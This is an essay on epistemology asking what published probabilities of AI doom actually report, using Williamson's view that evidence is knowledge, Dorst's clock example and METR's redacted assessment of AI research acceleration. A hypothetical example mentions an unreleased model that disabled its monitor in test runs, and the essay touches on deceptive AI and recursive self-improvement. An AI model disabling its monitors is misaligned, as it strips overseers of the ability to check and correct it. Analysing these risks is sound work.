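# What a published probability of AI doom should report when speakers are unsure what their evidence is

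## What might a published probability of AI doom be reporting?

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a stated probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. The expression probably started in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it spread in 2023, when well-known scientists began to warn of extinction after the release of GPT-4. News outlets now commonly report these figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed that figure with older ones: 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning neural network researcher, as high as 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive,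 Dario Amodei.

People who publish a probability of AI doom rarely say what it measures. A speaker who says 10% may be reporting how confident they feel, giving an opinion about how strongly the evidence supports catastrophe, or picking one of several values that the evidence might support. The difference doesn't matter when all three readings give the same number. For AI risk they can give different numbers, partly because speakers cannot always tell what their own evidence is.

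### The forms the number takes

Some speakers give only a figure. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, as Dina reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said more in 2023. He thought doom 70% likely, and thought that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable", as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction. The 70% is his own estimate of doom, while the 20% is roughly the lowest estimate he thinks the evidence lets other people reasonably hold.

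Hubinger's "over 10%" is a lower bound. Lower bounds are easy to defend and often sufficient for an argument about policy, but they leave out the actual estimate. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the likelihood of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that readers of such a sentence never learn the writer's estimate and anchor to the lowest number. Karnofsky's sentence also oddly gives two lower bounds for the same event, which differ only in how firmly he stands behind them.

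Lists of p(doom)s often credit Jan Leike with a range of 10–90%, but his interviewer proposed it. In August 2023, when Leike was co-leading OpenAI's project to align superintelligent AI, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview in which the host, Rob Wiblin, asked for his p(doom). Leike didn't think the question very useful, because the answer would depend more on "my current mood than any actual property of the world". Wiblin then guessed more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said that this was probably the range he would give too. He did give more specific numbers on other questions. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from that July, he gave 85% to some version of OpenAI's plan succeeding at aligning superintelligence, up from probably 60% a year earlier.

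Karnofsky's 10–90% looks identical but has a different meaning. In August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. That range limits what he finds reasonable, and someone could accept it while holding a quite precise estimate within it. The remark was also conditional, because Karnofsky was "nearcasting", which his blog Cold Takes explains as asking about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He later gave something closer to an estimate, as a single figure. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless. In 2011 Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, had used yet another form, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%",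 and added that nobody had a good estimate.

In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, and that he got 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk properly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In an interview with the *Guardian* a month later, he answered an attack by Huang. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

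If we take Hinton at his word, his number is a warning. But the car example only works on a listener who takes the 10% to be roughly right about something, and it doesn't explain what that something is. Axios suggests that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That may be right, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether 10% means "we have no idea" or is a careful estimate.

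Surveys also produce probabilities of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the most recent large panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Assuming slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Changing only the assumed rate of progress therefore changes the estimate for 2100 by a factor of five.

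These are not quite p(doom)s. They count the killing of a tenth of humanity, a much lower bar than extinction, and exclude a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, which most definitions would count as doom. An older survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%, because a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up. Neither figure is necessarily any participant's opinion, and we can ask the same question about each participant's answer as about Hubinger's.

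### One meaning for "doom"

Some apparent disagreement about p(doom) is only disagreement about what "doom" means. In a 2023 interview, Paul Christiano, who formerly led language model alignment at OpenAI, spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI and of a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with most humans dead (Fortune, 2023). He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. His p(doom) could therefore more than double, with no change in his views, depending on which outcome counts as doom.

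Time spans range from Huang's four years to a century. Conditions also vary and often go unstated. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to single numbers for this reason: a speaker who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe and one who thinks it can but won't may both say 80%, even though they disagree about what is worth trying.

From here on, doom means the proposition *h* that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome before 2100, with no condition on how fast AI advances or how governments respond. Dropping the conditions has the drawback just mentioned, that the number averages over the ways societies might react, but it ensures that any remaining difference between two reports is a difference in what they measure.

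### Chance, credence and evidential probability

"Probability" has at least three meanings here. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci, 2024) gives an example that separates them. A fair coin toss has decided whether the next toss will use a two-headed coin or a two-tailed one. You know this, but not the result of the first toss. What is the probability that the second toss lands heads?

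The *objective chance* of heads is already 0 or 1, depending on which coin is in play, whatever anyone knows. Your *credence* is how confident you actually are of heads, on a scale from 0 to 1. It could be anything, and if you feel lucky today it might be 0.8. The *evidential probability* is how strongly your evidence supports heads, however confident you are. Here it is ½. For a friend who saw the first toss it is 0 or 1, because the friend has different evidence.

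The same three probabilities can be distinguished when *h* is doom instead of heads. The objective chance of doom depends on facts about the world, such as how hard it is to make a superintelligent system safe and what the companies will do. Some of these facts may already be settled, as the choice of coin was. For example, if the available methods are bound to fail and nobody is going to stop development, the chance is already close to 1, and nobody knows it. A speaker's credence is how confident the speaker is in *h*. The evidential probability is how strongly the speaker's evidence (experiments on current models, arguments, the record of other technologies, the opinions of colleagues) supports *h*.

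Nobody who publishes a p(doom) can measure the objective chance of doom, and critics who call these estimates unscientific seem to have objective chance in mind. Huang has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years "not based on science", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). If critics want a measured frequency, they are right that these predictions lack one, but so does Huang's own estimate of zero. If they want a number that the evidence supports, both sides have to argue about the evidence.

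Some of the speakers quoted above seem to want their number to reflect more than their own confidence. Legg and Hinton both say that nobody has a good estimate, which would be a strange remark about one's own confidence, since it isn't obvious why Hinton would need a method of estimation to say how worried he is. Leike's complaint about his mood suggests the same, because mood is a perfectly good cause of a credence, and its influence is a defect only if the number ought to track something else.

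Buchanan and Dogramaci would go further. They hold that a credence just *is* a belief about an evidential probability, so being 20% confident of doom means believing that the evidential probability of doom is 20%. They reject the traditional Bayesian position that confidence is how strongly one holds a belief, and that the belief itself contains no number. On either view, the speaker's number can differ from the number that the evidence supports. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's view, this happens when the speaker's belief about the evidential probability is false.

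The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that evidential probability can't be defined as the confidence a perfectly rational being would have on the same evidence. Eder reconstructs his argument in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*. Suppose a logical truth is so complicated that, on our evidence, very probably no one is confident of it. A perfectly rational being would be confident of it and aware of being confident, so it would have evidence about itself that we lack and would not share our evidence. The example is artificial, but a similar problem arises for AI risk. Part of the present evidence is that human researchers have failed to work certain things out, and a being that had worked them out would not share that evidence. Eder replies for the Bayesians that we can drop the ideal being and speak instead of the credence one *ought* to have given the evidence, which is adequate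 for present purposes.

### The prior

Evidential probability needs a rule that takes a body of evidence to a number. Write *E* for the speaker's total evidence. The rule is

$$P(h\mid E)=\frac{P(h \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

where *P* is the *prior* and *P(E)* is above zero. The prior spreads probability over all the ways the world might be before any evidence comes in. The evidence then rules out every way in which *E* is false, and the formula asks what share of the remainder contains doom. Suppose the prior gives 0.30 to *E*, and 0.06 to *E* and doom together. Then the evidential probability of doom is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. (A real body of evidence is so detailed that its prior probability would be minute, but only the ratio matters.)

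"Prior" here means a function that fixes what every possible body of evidence would support, although the word often means what somebody happened to think before the latest news. Williamson describes the function as measuring "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation" and doesn't define it further.

A different prior gives a different answer on the same evidence. If it assigns 0.30 to *E* but only 0.015 to *E* and doom together, the evidential probability falls to 5%. Some philosophers, called permissivists, deny that exactly one prior is correct, and their position is easy to appreciate in the case of doom. No experiment tests a prior, because the prior determines how experiments bear on hypotheses. Giving equal shares to equal possibilities doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Doom starts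 at ½ if the possibilities are doom and no doom, but extinction alone starts at ¼ if they are extinction, permanent tyranny, stagnation and flourishing. Two careful people may also differ over how much weight to give a simple argument relative to a long run of past technologies that turned out fine, without either making an identifiable mistake.

Buchanan and Dogramaci use the coin case to answer wholesale scepticism about evidential probabilities. They say it is firm common sense that the probability of heads is ½, and that this ½ is neither a chance nor anybody's state of mind. Their reply seems right, and it shows that some evidential probabilities exist. But the coin case is symmetrical and doom is not, so the reply leaves open whether doom has a sharp evidential probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that a reader can accept their view and still doubt that there is a precise evidential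 probability of rain in Paris in exactly 100 years.

Even if the permissivists are right, most of the question about p(doom) remains. Each speaker then has their own prior, which consists of their standards for weighing evidence, and Eder's framework allows evidential probabilities to vary from person to person. A speaker can still fall short of those standards through mood, haste or a slip in reasoning, so "how confident am I?" and "what does my evidence support by my own standards?" remain separate questions. Disagreement changes meaning, though, because 5% and 20% could both be correct, each relative to its own prior. If a speaker's standards determine a set of priors rather than a single one, the evidence supports a range of values. Only someone who denies that evidence supports doom to any degree, even by a speaker's own standards, has nothing but credence to report.

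### The candidate reports

A value is a *candidate evidential probability* if, for all the speaker knows, it is the evidential probability of doom. A speaker who publishes a p(doom) could be reporting any of the following.

(a) The speaker's credence in *h*.

(b) The speaker may be reporting their best estimate of the evidential probability, *P(h|E)*. This could be the *expected evidential probability*, which is the average of the candidate values, each weighted by its probability of being correct. For candidates *p*₁, *p*₂, … with weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … that sum to 1, the average is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … The best estimate could also be the most probable candidate.

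(c) The candidates themselves, either as a range from lowest to highest or as a distribution that also gives the weights.

Suppose a speaker has two candidates for the evidential probability of doom, 5% with weight 0.6 and 40% with weight 0.4, and on an anxious morning feels about 30% confident of doom. Report (a), the felt confidence, is 30%. The expected evidential probability is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%, though the most probable candidate is 5%. Report (c) is "5% to 40%", with or without the weights. All of these are honest answers to "what's your p(doom)?", and a newspaper would print any of them without distinguishing between them.

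The choice makes no difference if the speaker is rational and is certain, and right, about what the evidence is and what it supports. The only candidate is then *P(h|E)* itself, with weight 1. Every version of (b) averages this single value and so gives the same number, and the range in (c) shrinks to a point. A rational speaker in this position also has a credence that matches the evidential probability, so (a) gives the same number too. You are in this position with the trick coin, where ½ is your credence (if you are sensible), your best estimate and the only candidate.

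If any part of that description is false of a speaker, the reports can differ. An anxious or careless speaker may have a credence that fits none of the candidates. A speaker who doubts which prior is right, or cannot work out what it implies, has several candidates even when they know exactly what their evidence is. A speaker can also be unsure what *E* is, because people do not always know what they know. This last doubt gets much less attention than the others, since most people assume they can at least tell what information they have.

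## How can speakers fail to know what their evidence is?

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that your evidence is all and only what you know, or E=K for short. Knowing something depends on the world as well as on how things seem to you, so anyone who accepts E=K should expect people to be wrong about their own evidence now and then. A natural alternative is that your evidence consists of how things seem to you, including what you seem to see, remember and have read. It's hard to imagine being mistaken about that, but Williamson also argues that people are not always in a position to know even how things seem to them, so adopting this view may not solve the problem.

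### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson starts from how people use evidence. They look for the hypothesis that best explains it, work out how probable it makes a hypothesis, and rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. For this, evidence has to consist of propositions, which can be true or false. The proposition that test scores doubled last year is inconsistent with the hypothesis that they stayed flat, but a graph of the scores isn't itself inconsistent with anything. The propositions also have to be true, because a false one could rule out a correct hypothesis.

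Williamson argues that a true proposition isn't part of your evidence just because you have good reason to believe it. He imagines watching a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back. You have watched a long run of draws, all red, and you reasonably and correctly conclude that the next draw, which you haven't watched yet, was red too. The hypothesis that the first draw was black and the hypothesis that the unwatched draw was black each contradict something you truly and reasonably believe, but your evidence rules out only a black first draw. The obvious explanation is that you know the first ball was red, but only have good reason to believe that the unwatched one was.

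Evidence would also multiply too easily if having good reasons to believe something were enough to make it evidence. You could add to your evidence that the unseen ball was red, use the enlarged evidence to conclude that the ball after it was red, add that too, and so on. Williamson calls this a chain reaction. Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way when someone concludes that a model is probably deceptive and then treats its deceptiveness as evidence in the next argument.

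The remaining claim is that *everything* you know is evidence. Williamson's main argument is that knowing a proposition seems to be enough to make it evidence. If you know it, you can already use it to rule out hypotheses and test explanations.

In the formula for evidential probability, *E* then becomes the conjunction of everything the speaker knows, so anything the speaker knows has an evidential probability of 1 for them. That probability can still fall later if new information undermines the knowledge. Huang's zero for 2030 would be exactly right if he knew that AI won't end the world by then. If he doesn't know it, it isn't part of his evidence, however confident he is.

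### The argument against luminosity

A condition is *luminous* if, whenever you are in it, you are in a position to know that you are in it. Selim Berker explains in *Luminosity Regained* that if you are in a position to know something, and you do what you can to decide whether it's true, then you do know it.

Williamson's test case is feeling cold, which looks as luminous as anything could. A woman wakes at dawn freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Williamson divides the morning into milliseconds, *t*₀, *t*₁, … *t*ₙ (about 22 million if dawn is at six). His argument has four premises.

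1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at *t*ᵢ, she knows at *t*ᵢ that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at *t*ᵢ that she feels cold, she does feel cold at *t*ᵢ₊₁.
3. She feels cold at *t*₀.
4. She doesn't feel cold at *t*ₙ.

She feels cold at *t*₀, so by luminosity she knows it. By the margin for error, she therefore feels cold at *t*₁. She then knows that too, so she feels cold at *t*₂. After 22 million rounds she feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 4. Premises 3 and 4 are true by the setup of the story, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity. So at some point in the morning the woman feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

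The argument for a margin for error is that knowledge requires *safety*. To know something, you mustn't have come close to believing it falsely. In *Are We Luminous?*, Amia Srinivasan (2013) gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it's raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing a film of rain. They don't know that it's raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. The woman's sensations hardly change in a millisecond, so at *t*ᵢ₊₁ she would still be inclined to believe that she feels cold. If she has stopped feeling cold by then, her true belief at *t*ᵢ was too close to a mistake to be knowledge.

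This argument works even with an exact boundary, unlike the old puzzle in which losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so that nobody is ever bald. Srinivasan supposes that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of some sensation. A woman with exactly 100 units then feels cold, but she can't know it, since she would be inclined to believe the same with very slightly less than 100, when it would be false.

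### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The same argument works for any condition that a person can leave gradually enough, and knowing something is one of these. Suppose a researcher hears in a private talk that an unreleased model disabled its monitor in most of the test runs. The next day she knows that it did. Her memory then fades imperceptibly from day to day. Ten years later she no longer knows, because she has only a vague impression that she might equally have had if the true figure were a quarter. If knowing were luminous, then on every day that she knew the result she could know that she knew it. By the margin for error, she would also know the result on the following day, and so on through all ten years. So on some days she must know the result but be unable to know that she knows it, however carefully she thinks.

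Given E=K, the result is part of her evidence on those days, but she can't tell that it is. She can't fix this by excluding anything doubtful, because her evidence is whatever she knows, regardless of what she decides to count as evidence.

The opposite mistake is easier to make. People can fail to know something without being able to tell. A false belief from a source that nobody had reason to doubt is enough to show this, without any example of gradual change. Someone who reads a fabricated test result may have the same experiences and confidence as someone who reads a genuine one, but according to E=K, the reader of the genuine result has more evidence.

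### Why perfect reasoning doesn't help

Suppose a speaker knows the right prior and never makes a mistake in reasoning. They know some proposition *k* that bears on doom, but aren't in a position to know that they know it. So for all they know, their evidence lacks *k*. If their evidence supports doom to degree 30% with *k* and 10% without it, they can calculate both numbers without knowing which is the evidential probability.

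*Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) describes a toy example, based on one of Williamson's, in which we can calculate everything. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which its owner sets at random each day to one of the twelve hour positions. You glance at it. If the hand is at *n*, you learn only that it is somewhere from *n* − 1 to *n* + 1. You know all this in advance, including that each position has a prior probability of 1/12.

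Suppose the hand is at 2. Your evidence leaves open 1, 2 and 3, each with probability 1/3, so the evidential probability that the hand is at an odd number is 2/3. But if the hand were at 1, your evidence would leave open 12, 1 and 2, and the probability of an odd number would be 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if the hand were at 3. Since you can't tell whether the hand is at 1, 2 or 3, you can't tell whether the evidential probability of an odd number is 1/3 or 2/3, even though you know the prior and make no arithmetic mistakes.

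You can work out what your evidence is from your own confidence only if you know that your confidence is what the evidence supports. Without that knowledge, you can't infer that the hand is at 2 from being 2/3 confident of an odd number. Dorst points out that someone can have rational credences, know what those credences are, and still be unsure whether they are rational. A speaker could therefore publish the right p(doom) and have no way of knowing that it was right.

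### Reading METR's redacted assessment

A recent case shows how this affects people who publish a p(doom). On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

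Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers still got the results for one index of model capabilities, on which Bot Mutiny reports that scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

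A reader of METR's assessment doesn't learn from it that the rate has doubled, and has at best good reason to believe it. METR says only that a doubling is *likely*, and nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. The redactions alone don't show that the reader lacks knowledge, since most of what anyone knows about science comes from people whose data they have never seen. Some readers won't notice that they don't know the rate has doubled, because news coverage can drop the qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states in its summary that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, and omits "likely".

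A weaker claim is a better candidate for knowledge. Let *k* be the proposition that Anthropic's progress has sped up at all. All the estimates above are greater than 1, and METR had other evidence too. If METR's staff know *k*, a reader who trusts them can know it too. Whether the staff know *k* depends on whether they could easily have reached the same conclusion if it had been false, and that depends partly on the redacted evidence. There are many possible versions of that evidence, ranging in tiny steps from decisive to flimsy. METR would probably have hedged more if its evidence had been flimsy, but versions only a few steps apart would have led to the same published text. A reader could therefore know *k* in one version and not in another, despite reading the same text in both.

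What difference does this make to the reader's evidence about doom? Write *E*⁻ for the evidence of a reader who doesn't know *k*. It includes the fact that METR reached its conclusion, but not *k*, so the evidential probability of doom has to allow for *k* being false:

$$P(h\mid E^-)=P(h\mid k, E^-)\,P(k\mid E^-)+P(h\mid \text{not-}k, E^-)\,P(\text{not-}k\mid E^-)$$

A reader who knows *k* and is otherwise in the same position has an evidential probability of *P(h | k, E⁻)*. This number is higher if faster progress makes doom more likely.

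The gap is probably small for *k*, since the published figures already make *k* very probable. It could be much larger for the claim that AI is causing most of the acceleration, for which the public evidence is thin. That claim matters more for doom, because AI that speeds up AI research could lead to better AI that speeds it up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the claim. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She accepts the finding anyway, and calls it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

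The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts it too, but made only minor updates because he had already concluded as much from the labs' statements and the trend. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) If he already knew that AI was speeding up the research, the assessment added little to his evidence. If he only had a well-founded belief, the assessment may have turned it into knowledge, in which case his evidence changed more than he noticed. He might find it hard to say which happened, even if he were completely honest about his reasoning.

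Readers could already have made the opposite mistake in August, when Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who took the public sentence at face value would have thought they knew the factor was below 2. Anthropic didn't know this itself, so the reader hadn't learned it from Anthropic, and couldn't have discovered that by rereading the sentence.

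### Doubts about the prior and about logic

Even METR's staff, who saw what Anthropic redacted, weren't sure what to make of it. METR says much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations". Someone can know what is in a document and still not know how strongly it supports a conclusion, so the staff's doubt needn't be about which evidence they had.

*Higher-order uncertainty* is rational uncertainty about what degree of confidence one's evidence supports. It can come from doubt about which evidence one has, which prior is right, or what follows logically from the evidence. Dorst's clock is a pure case of doubt about the evidence, since the prior is known and the calculation is trivial. His example of a sleep-deprived student is close to a pure case of doubt about logic. The student solves a maths problem and gets 427, but a teaching assistant wrongly says the answer is way off. The problem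 entails that the answer is 427, so on the usual rules of probability the evidence makes 427 certain, but the student is in no position to be sure of that. Similarly, someone can read every step of a long argument about whether training produces deceptive AI and be unable to see whether the conclusion follows.

A speaker who makes no mistake about the data or the logic can still doubt their prior because they are unsure which standards for weighing evidence are right.

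Only doubt about the evidence comes from the failure of luminosity described here. Doubt about logic and doubt about the prior would remain even if everyone could always tell exactly what they knew. More time, or a computer, can reduce doubt about logic, and philosophical argument might reduce doubt about the prior. Doubt about the evidence can remain after both, because the woman on the cold morning is already thinking as hard as she can. A thermometer would measure the temperature of the room, not how cold she feels. More disclosure would help a reader of METR's assessment, but it would do so by providing new evidence rather than by revealing what the old evidence was.

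A speaker who says "I'm very uncertain about my p(doom)" may have any or all of these doubts. I suspect that doubt about the prior is usually the largest, given how little people agree about it. Doubt about the evidence is harder to get rid of, and speakers are less likely to notice it.

### Berker's defence of luminosity

Berker thinks that Williamson hasn't justified the margin for error. Safety requires only that you don't *falsely believe* the same thing in a very similar case. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold. Then she never has a false belief all morning, and safety gives no reason to deny that she knew she felt cold right up to the end. To block this, Williamson could assume that if she believes she feels cold at one moment, she still believes it a millisecond later. But then she would still believe it at noon, so the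 assumption repeats the baldness puzzle.

It would be a strange coincidence if belief and feeling stopped together without being connected. Berker suggests that they may be connected by their nature. Perhaps if someone has done everything possible to decide whether she feels cold, and believes that she does, then she does. Many people who think feelings are luminous think so for this reason, and Berker argues that assuming they're wrong begs the question against them.

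In reply, Srinivasan replaces the assumption about what the woman believes a millisecond later with one about what she could easily have believed. People have stable dispositions. If you see a jar of 1,000 marbles and believe that it holds a lot of marbles, you are disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999. Likewise, if the woman believes that she feels cold at *t*ᵢ, there is a very similar possible case in which she has exactly the sensations of *t*ᵢ₊₁ and still believes that she feels cold. If she no longer feels cold at *t*ᵢ₊₁, her belief in that possible case is false, and the case is similar enough to her actual one that her actual belief isn't knowledge.

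Berker anticipated a move like this. He says that applying it repeatedly leads to a possible person who feels as hot as if she were at the centre of the sun but believes that she feels cold, and he doubts that there could be such a person. Srinivasan doesn't find her so hard to imagine. Many small steps between similar cases add up to a large difference, so this person would be nothing like the woman in the story. She might be the victim of prolonged psychological priming, or have a philosophical theory that makes her distrust her own feelings.

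This reply fails if feeling and belief are connected by their nature, as Srinivasan accepts. She then turns to degrees of confidence. At the last moment the woman feels cold, she is just confident enough to count as believing it. A millisecond later she no longer feels cold, and she is almost as confident that she does, but not confident enough to believe it. On Williamson's stricter version of safety, that nearly equal confidence in something untrue means she didn't know she felt cold a millisecond earlier. I find this less convincing than the reply about dispositions, because it isn't obvious that a belief is unreliable merely because the believer would have been nearly as confident, without believing, in a case where it was untrue. Srinivasan allows that a determined opponent can refuse to count neighbouring cases as similar, though she thinks doing so has serious drawbacks.

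This dispute matters less for p(doom) than it might seem. Feeling cold is plausibly connected to believing that one feels cold, but there is no comparable connection between knowing that Anthropic's progress has sped up and believing that one knows it. The readers who misjudged the August report show how easily someone can wrongly believe that they know something. If evidence is knowledge, people can be mistaken about their evidence even if Berker is completely right about feelings. His defence helps a speaker only if evidence consists of things like feelings.

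### Evidence that its owner can always recognise

Some philosophers think that people must always be able to tell what their evidence is. Berker describes the appeal of this view. Being rational seems to mean doing the best you can with what you have, and it's odd to call someone irrational for failing to respond to a fact they couldn't have discovered by reflection. On this view, someone who reads a genuine test result and someone who reads a perfect forgery have the same evidence, something like "it seems to me that I have read that the model disabled its monitor". If people can always tell how things seem to them, both readers can tell what their evidence is. A speaker who also knows the right prior and can do the calculation then knows the evidential probability of doom. If that speaker is rational, their credence and best estimate both equal that probability, and their range contains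 only that number.

Restricting evidence to how things seem removes doubt about what the evidence is, but it makes the speaker's number depend more on the prior, which was already the most disputed part. If all that METR's readers have is that they seem to have read certain words, the prior has to determine how likely it is that the words are genuine, that METR is honest and that the redacted evidence is any good. Two speakers could recognise their evidence perfectly and be further from agreeing on a number than before.

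A more ambitious view, which Dorst calls *Access Internalism*, holds that if your evidence supports a proposition to degree *t*, then your evidence makes it certain that it supports the proposition to that degree. Declan Smithies and Michael Titelbaum, among others, defend versions of it. This view would rule out rational doubt about what the evidence supports, whatever the source of the doubt, including the prior and logic. A speaker with several candidates for the evidential probability of doom would have made a mistake, and a published range would record that mistake. But it seems sensible for the sleep-deprived student to wonder whether the evidence supports 427, and for people to become less sure of their judgement when a well-informed colleague disagrees. Dorst notes that explaining such reactions is the main challenge for the view.

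Wherever the clock's hand points, the evidence makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" more probable than the right one, so someone about to bet on the question should prefer not to look. Dorst suggests an intermediate view that avoids such results. It uses a principle called *Trust*, which says roughly that learning that it's rational to be confident of something should make you confident of it. Trust allows higher-order uncertainty, but it doesn't allow you to be certain of something while doubting that your evidence warrants certainty. Given E=K, that is exactly the situation of someone who knows something without being in a position to know that they know it.

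If Trust is right, the researcher with the fading memory can't be exactly as Williamson describes her. But Trust is compatible with the case of the reader of the forgery, who doesn't know the result but can't tell by introspection that they don't. A speaker in this position can still have several candidates for the evidential probability of doom.

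## How far apart can the possible reports come?

We can use a small model to calculate how far apart these candidates can be, and how far apart the reports based on them can be. We chose its numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. This kind of model comes from Williamson's *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), the source of Dorst's unmarked clock.

### A safety test with five results

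An AI company runs a safety test whose result is a whole number from 1 (reassuring) to 5 (alarming). Beforehand, all five results are equally likely. The speaker attends a talk where the company shows the result as a bar on an unlabelled chart. They only glimpse the chart, so they learn the bar's height only to within one step. If the result is 3, for example, they know only that it is 2, 3 or 4.

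The speaker also knows the probability of doom given each result and everything else they know. This probability is 1% for results 1 and 2, 4% for result 3, 25% for result 4 and 61% for result 5. The results that the glimpse leaves open are equally likely, so the evidential probability of doom is the average of the probabilities for those results.

| Actual result | Probability of doom given that result | Results left open | Evidential probability of doom |
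|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1, 2 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1, 2, 3 | (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 2, 3, 4 | (1 + 4 + 25)/3 = 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 3, 4, 5 | (4 + 25 + 61)/3 = 30% |
| 5 | 61% | 4, 5 | (25 + 61)/2 = 43% |

Suppose the result is 3. The evidential probability of doom is then 10%. But for all the speaker knows, the result is 2 or 4, in which case the evidential probability is 2% or 30%. These three candidates are equally probable on the speaker's evidence, so the expected evidential probability is

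$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2\%+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10\%+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 30\%=14\%$$

The table doesn't determine the speaker's credence, which might be 5% if the presenter was reassuring or 20% after a bad night. So although the evidence supports 10%, the speaker could publish 5%, 20%, 14% or "2% to 30%".

Other numbers would separate the reports further. Suppose doom has no chance at results 1 to 4 and a 90% chance at result 5. At result 3 the evidential probability is zero, since the speaker knows the result isn't 5. But if the result were 4, the evidential probability would be (0 + 0 + 90)/3 = 30%. The candidates are therefore 0%, 0% and 30%, which average 10%. A person with this evidence could report either Huang's zero or a p(doom) of 10%.

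### Why the speaker can't tell which number is right

In the original version, the speaker knows that the result is 2, 3 or 4. They can't just average the risks at those three results and get 10% because, as with Dorst's clock, they don't know that they know this. The speaker knows that the result is 2, 3 or 4 only when it is 3. So although they do know it, the probability on their evidence that they know it is just 1/3.

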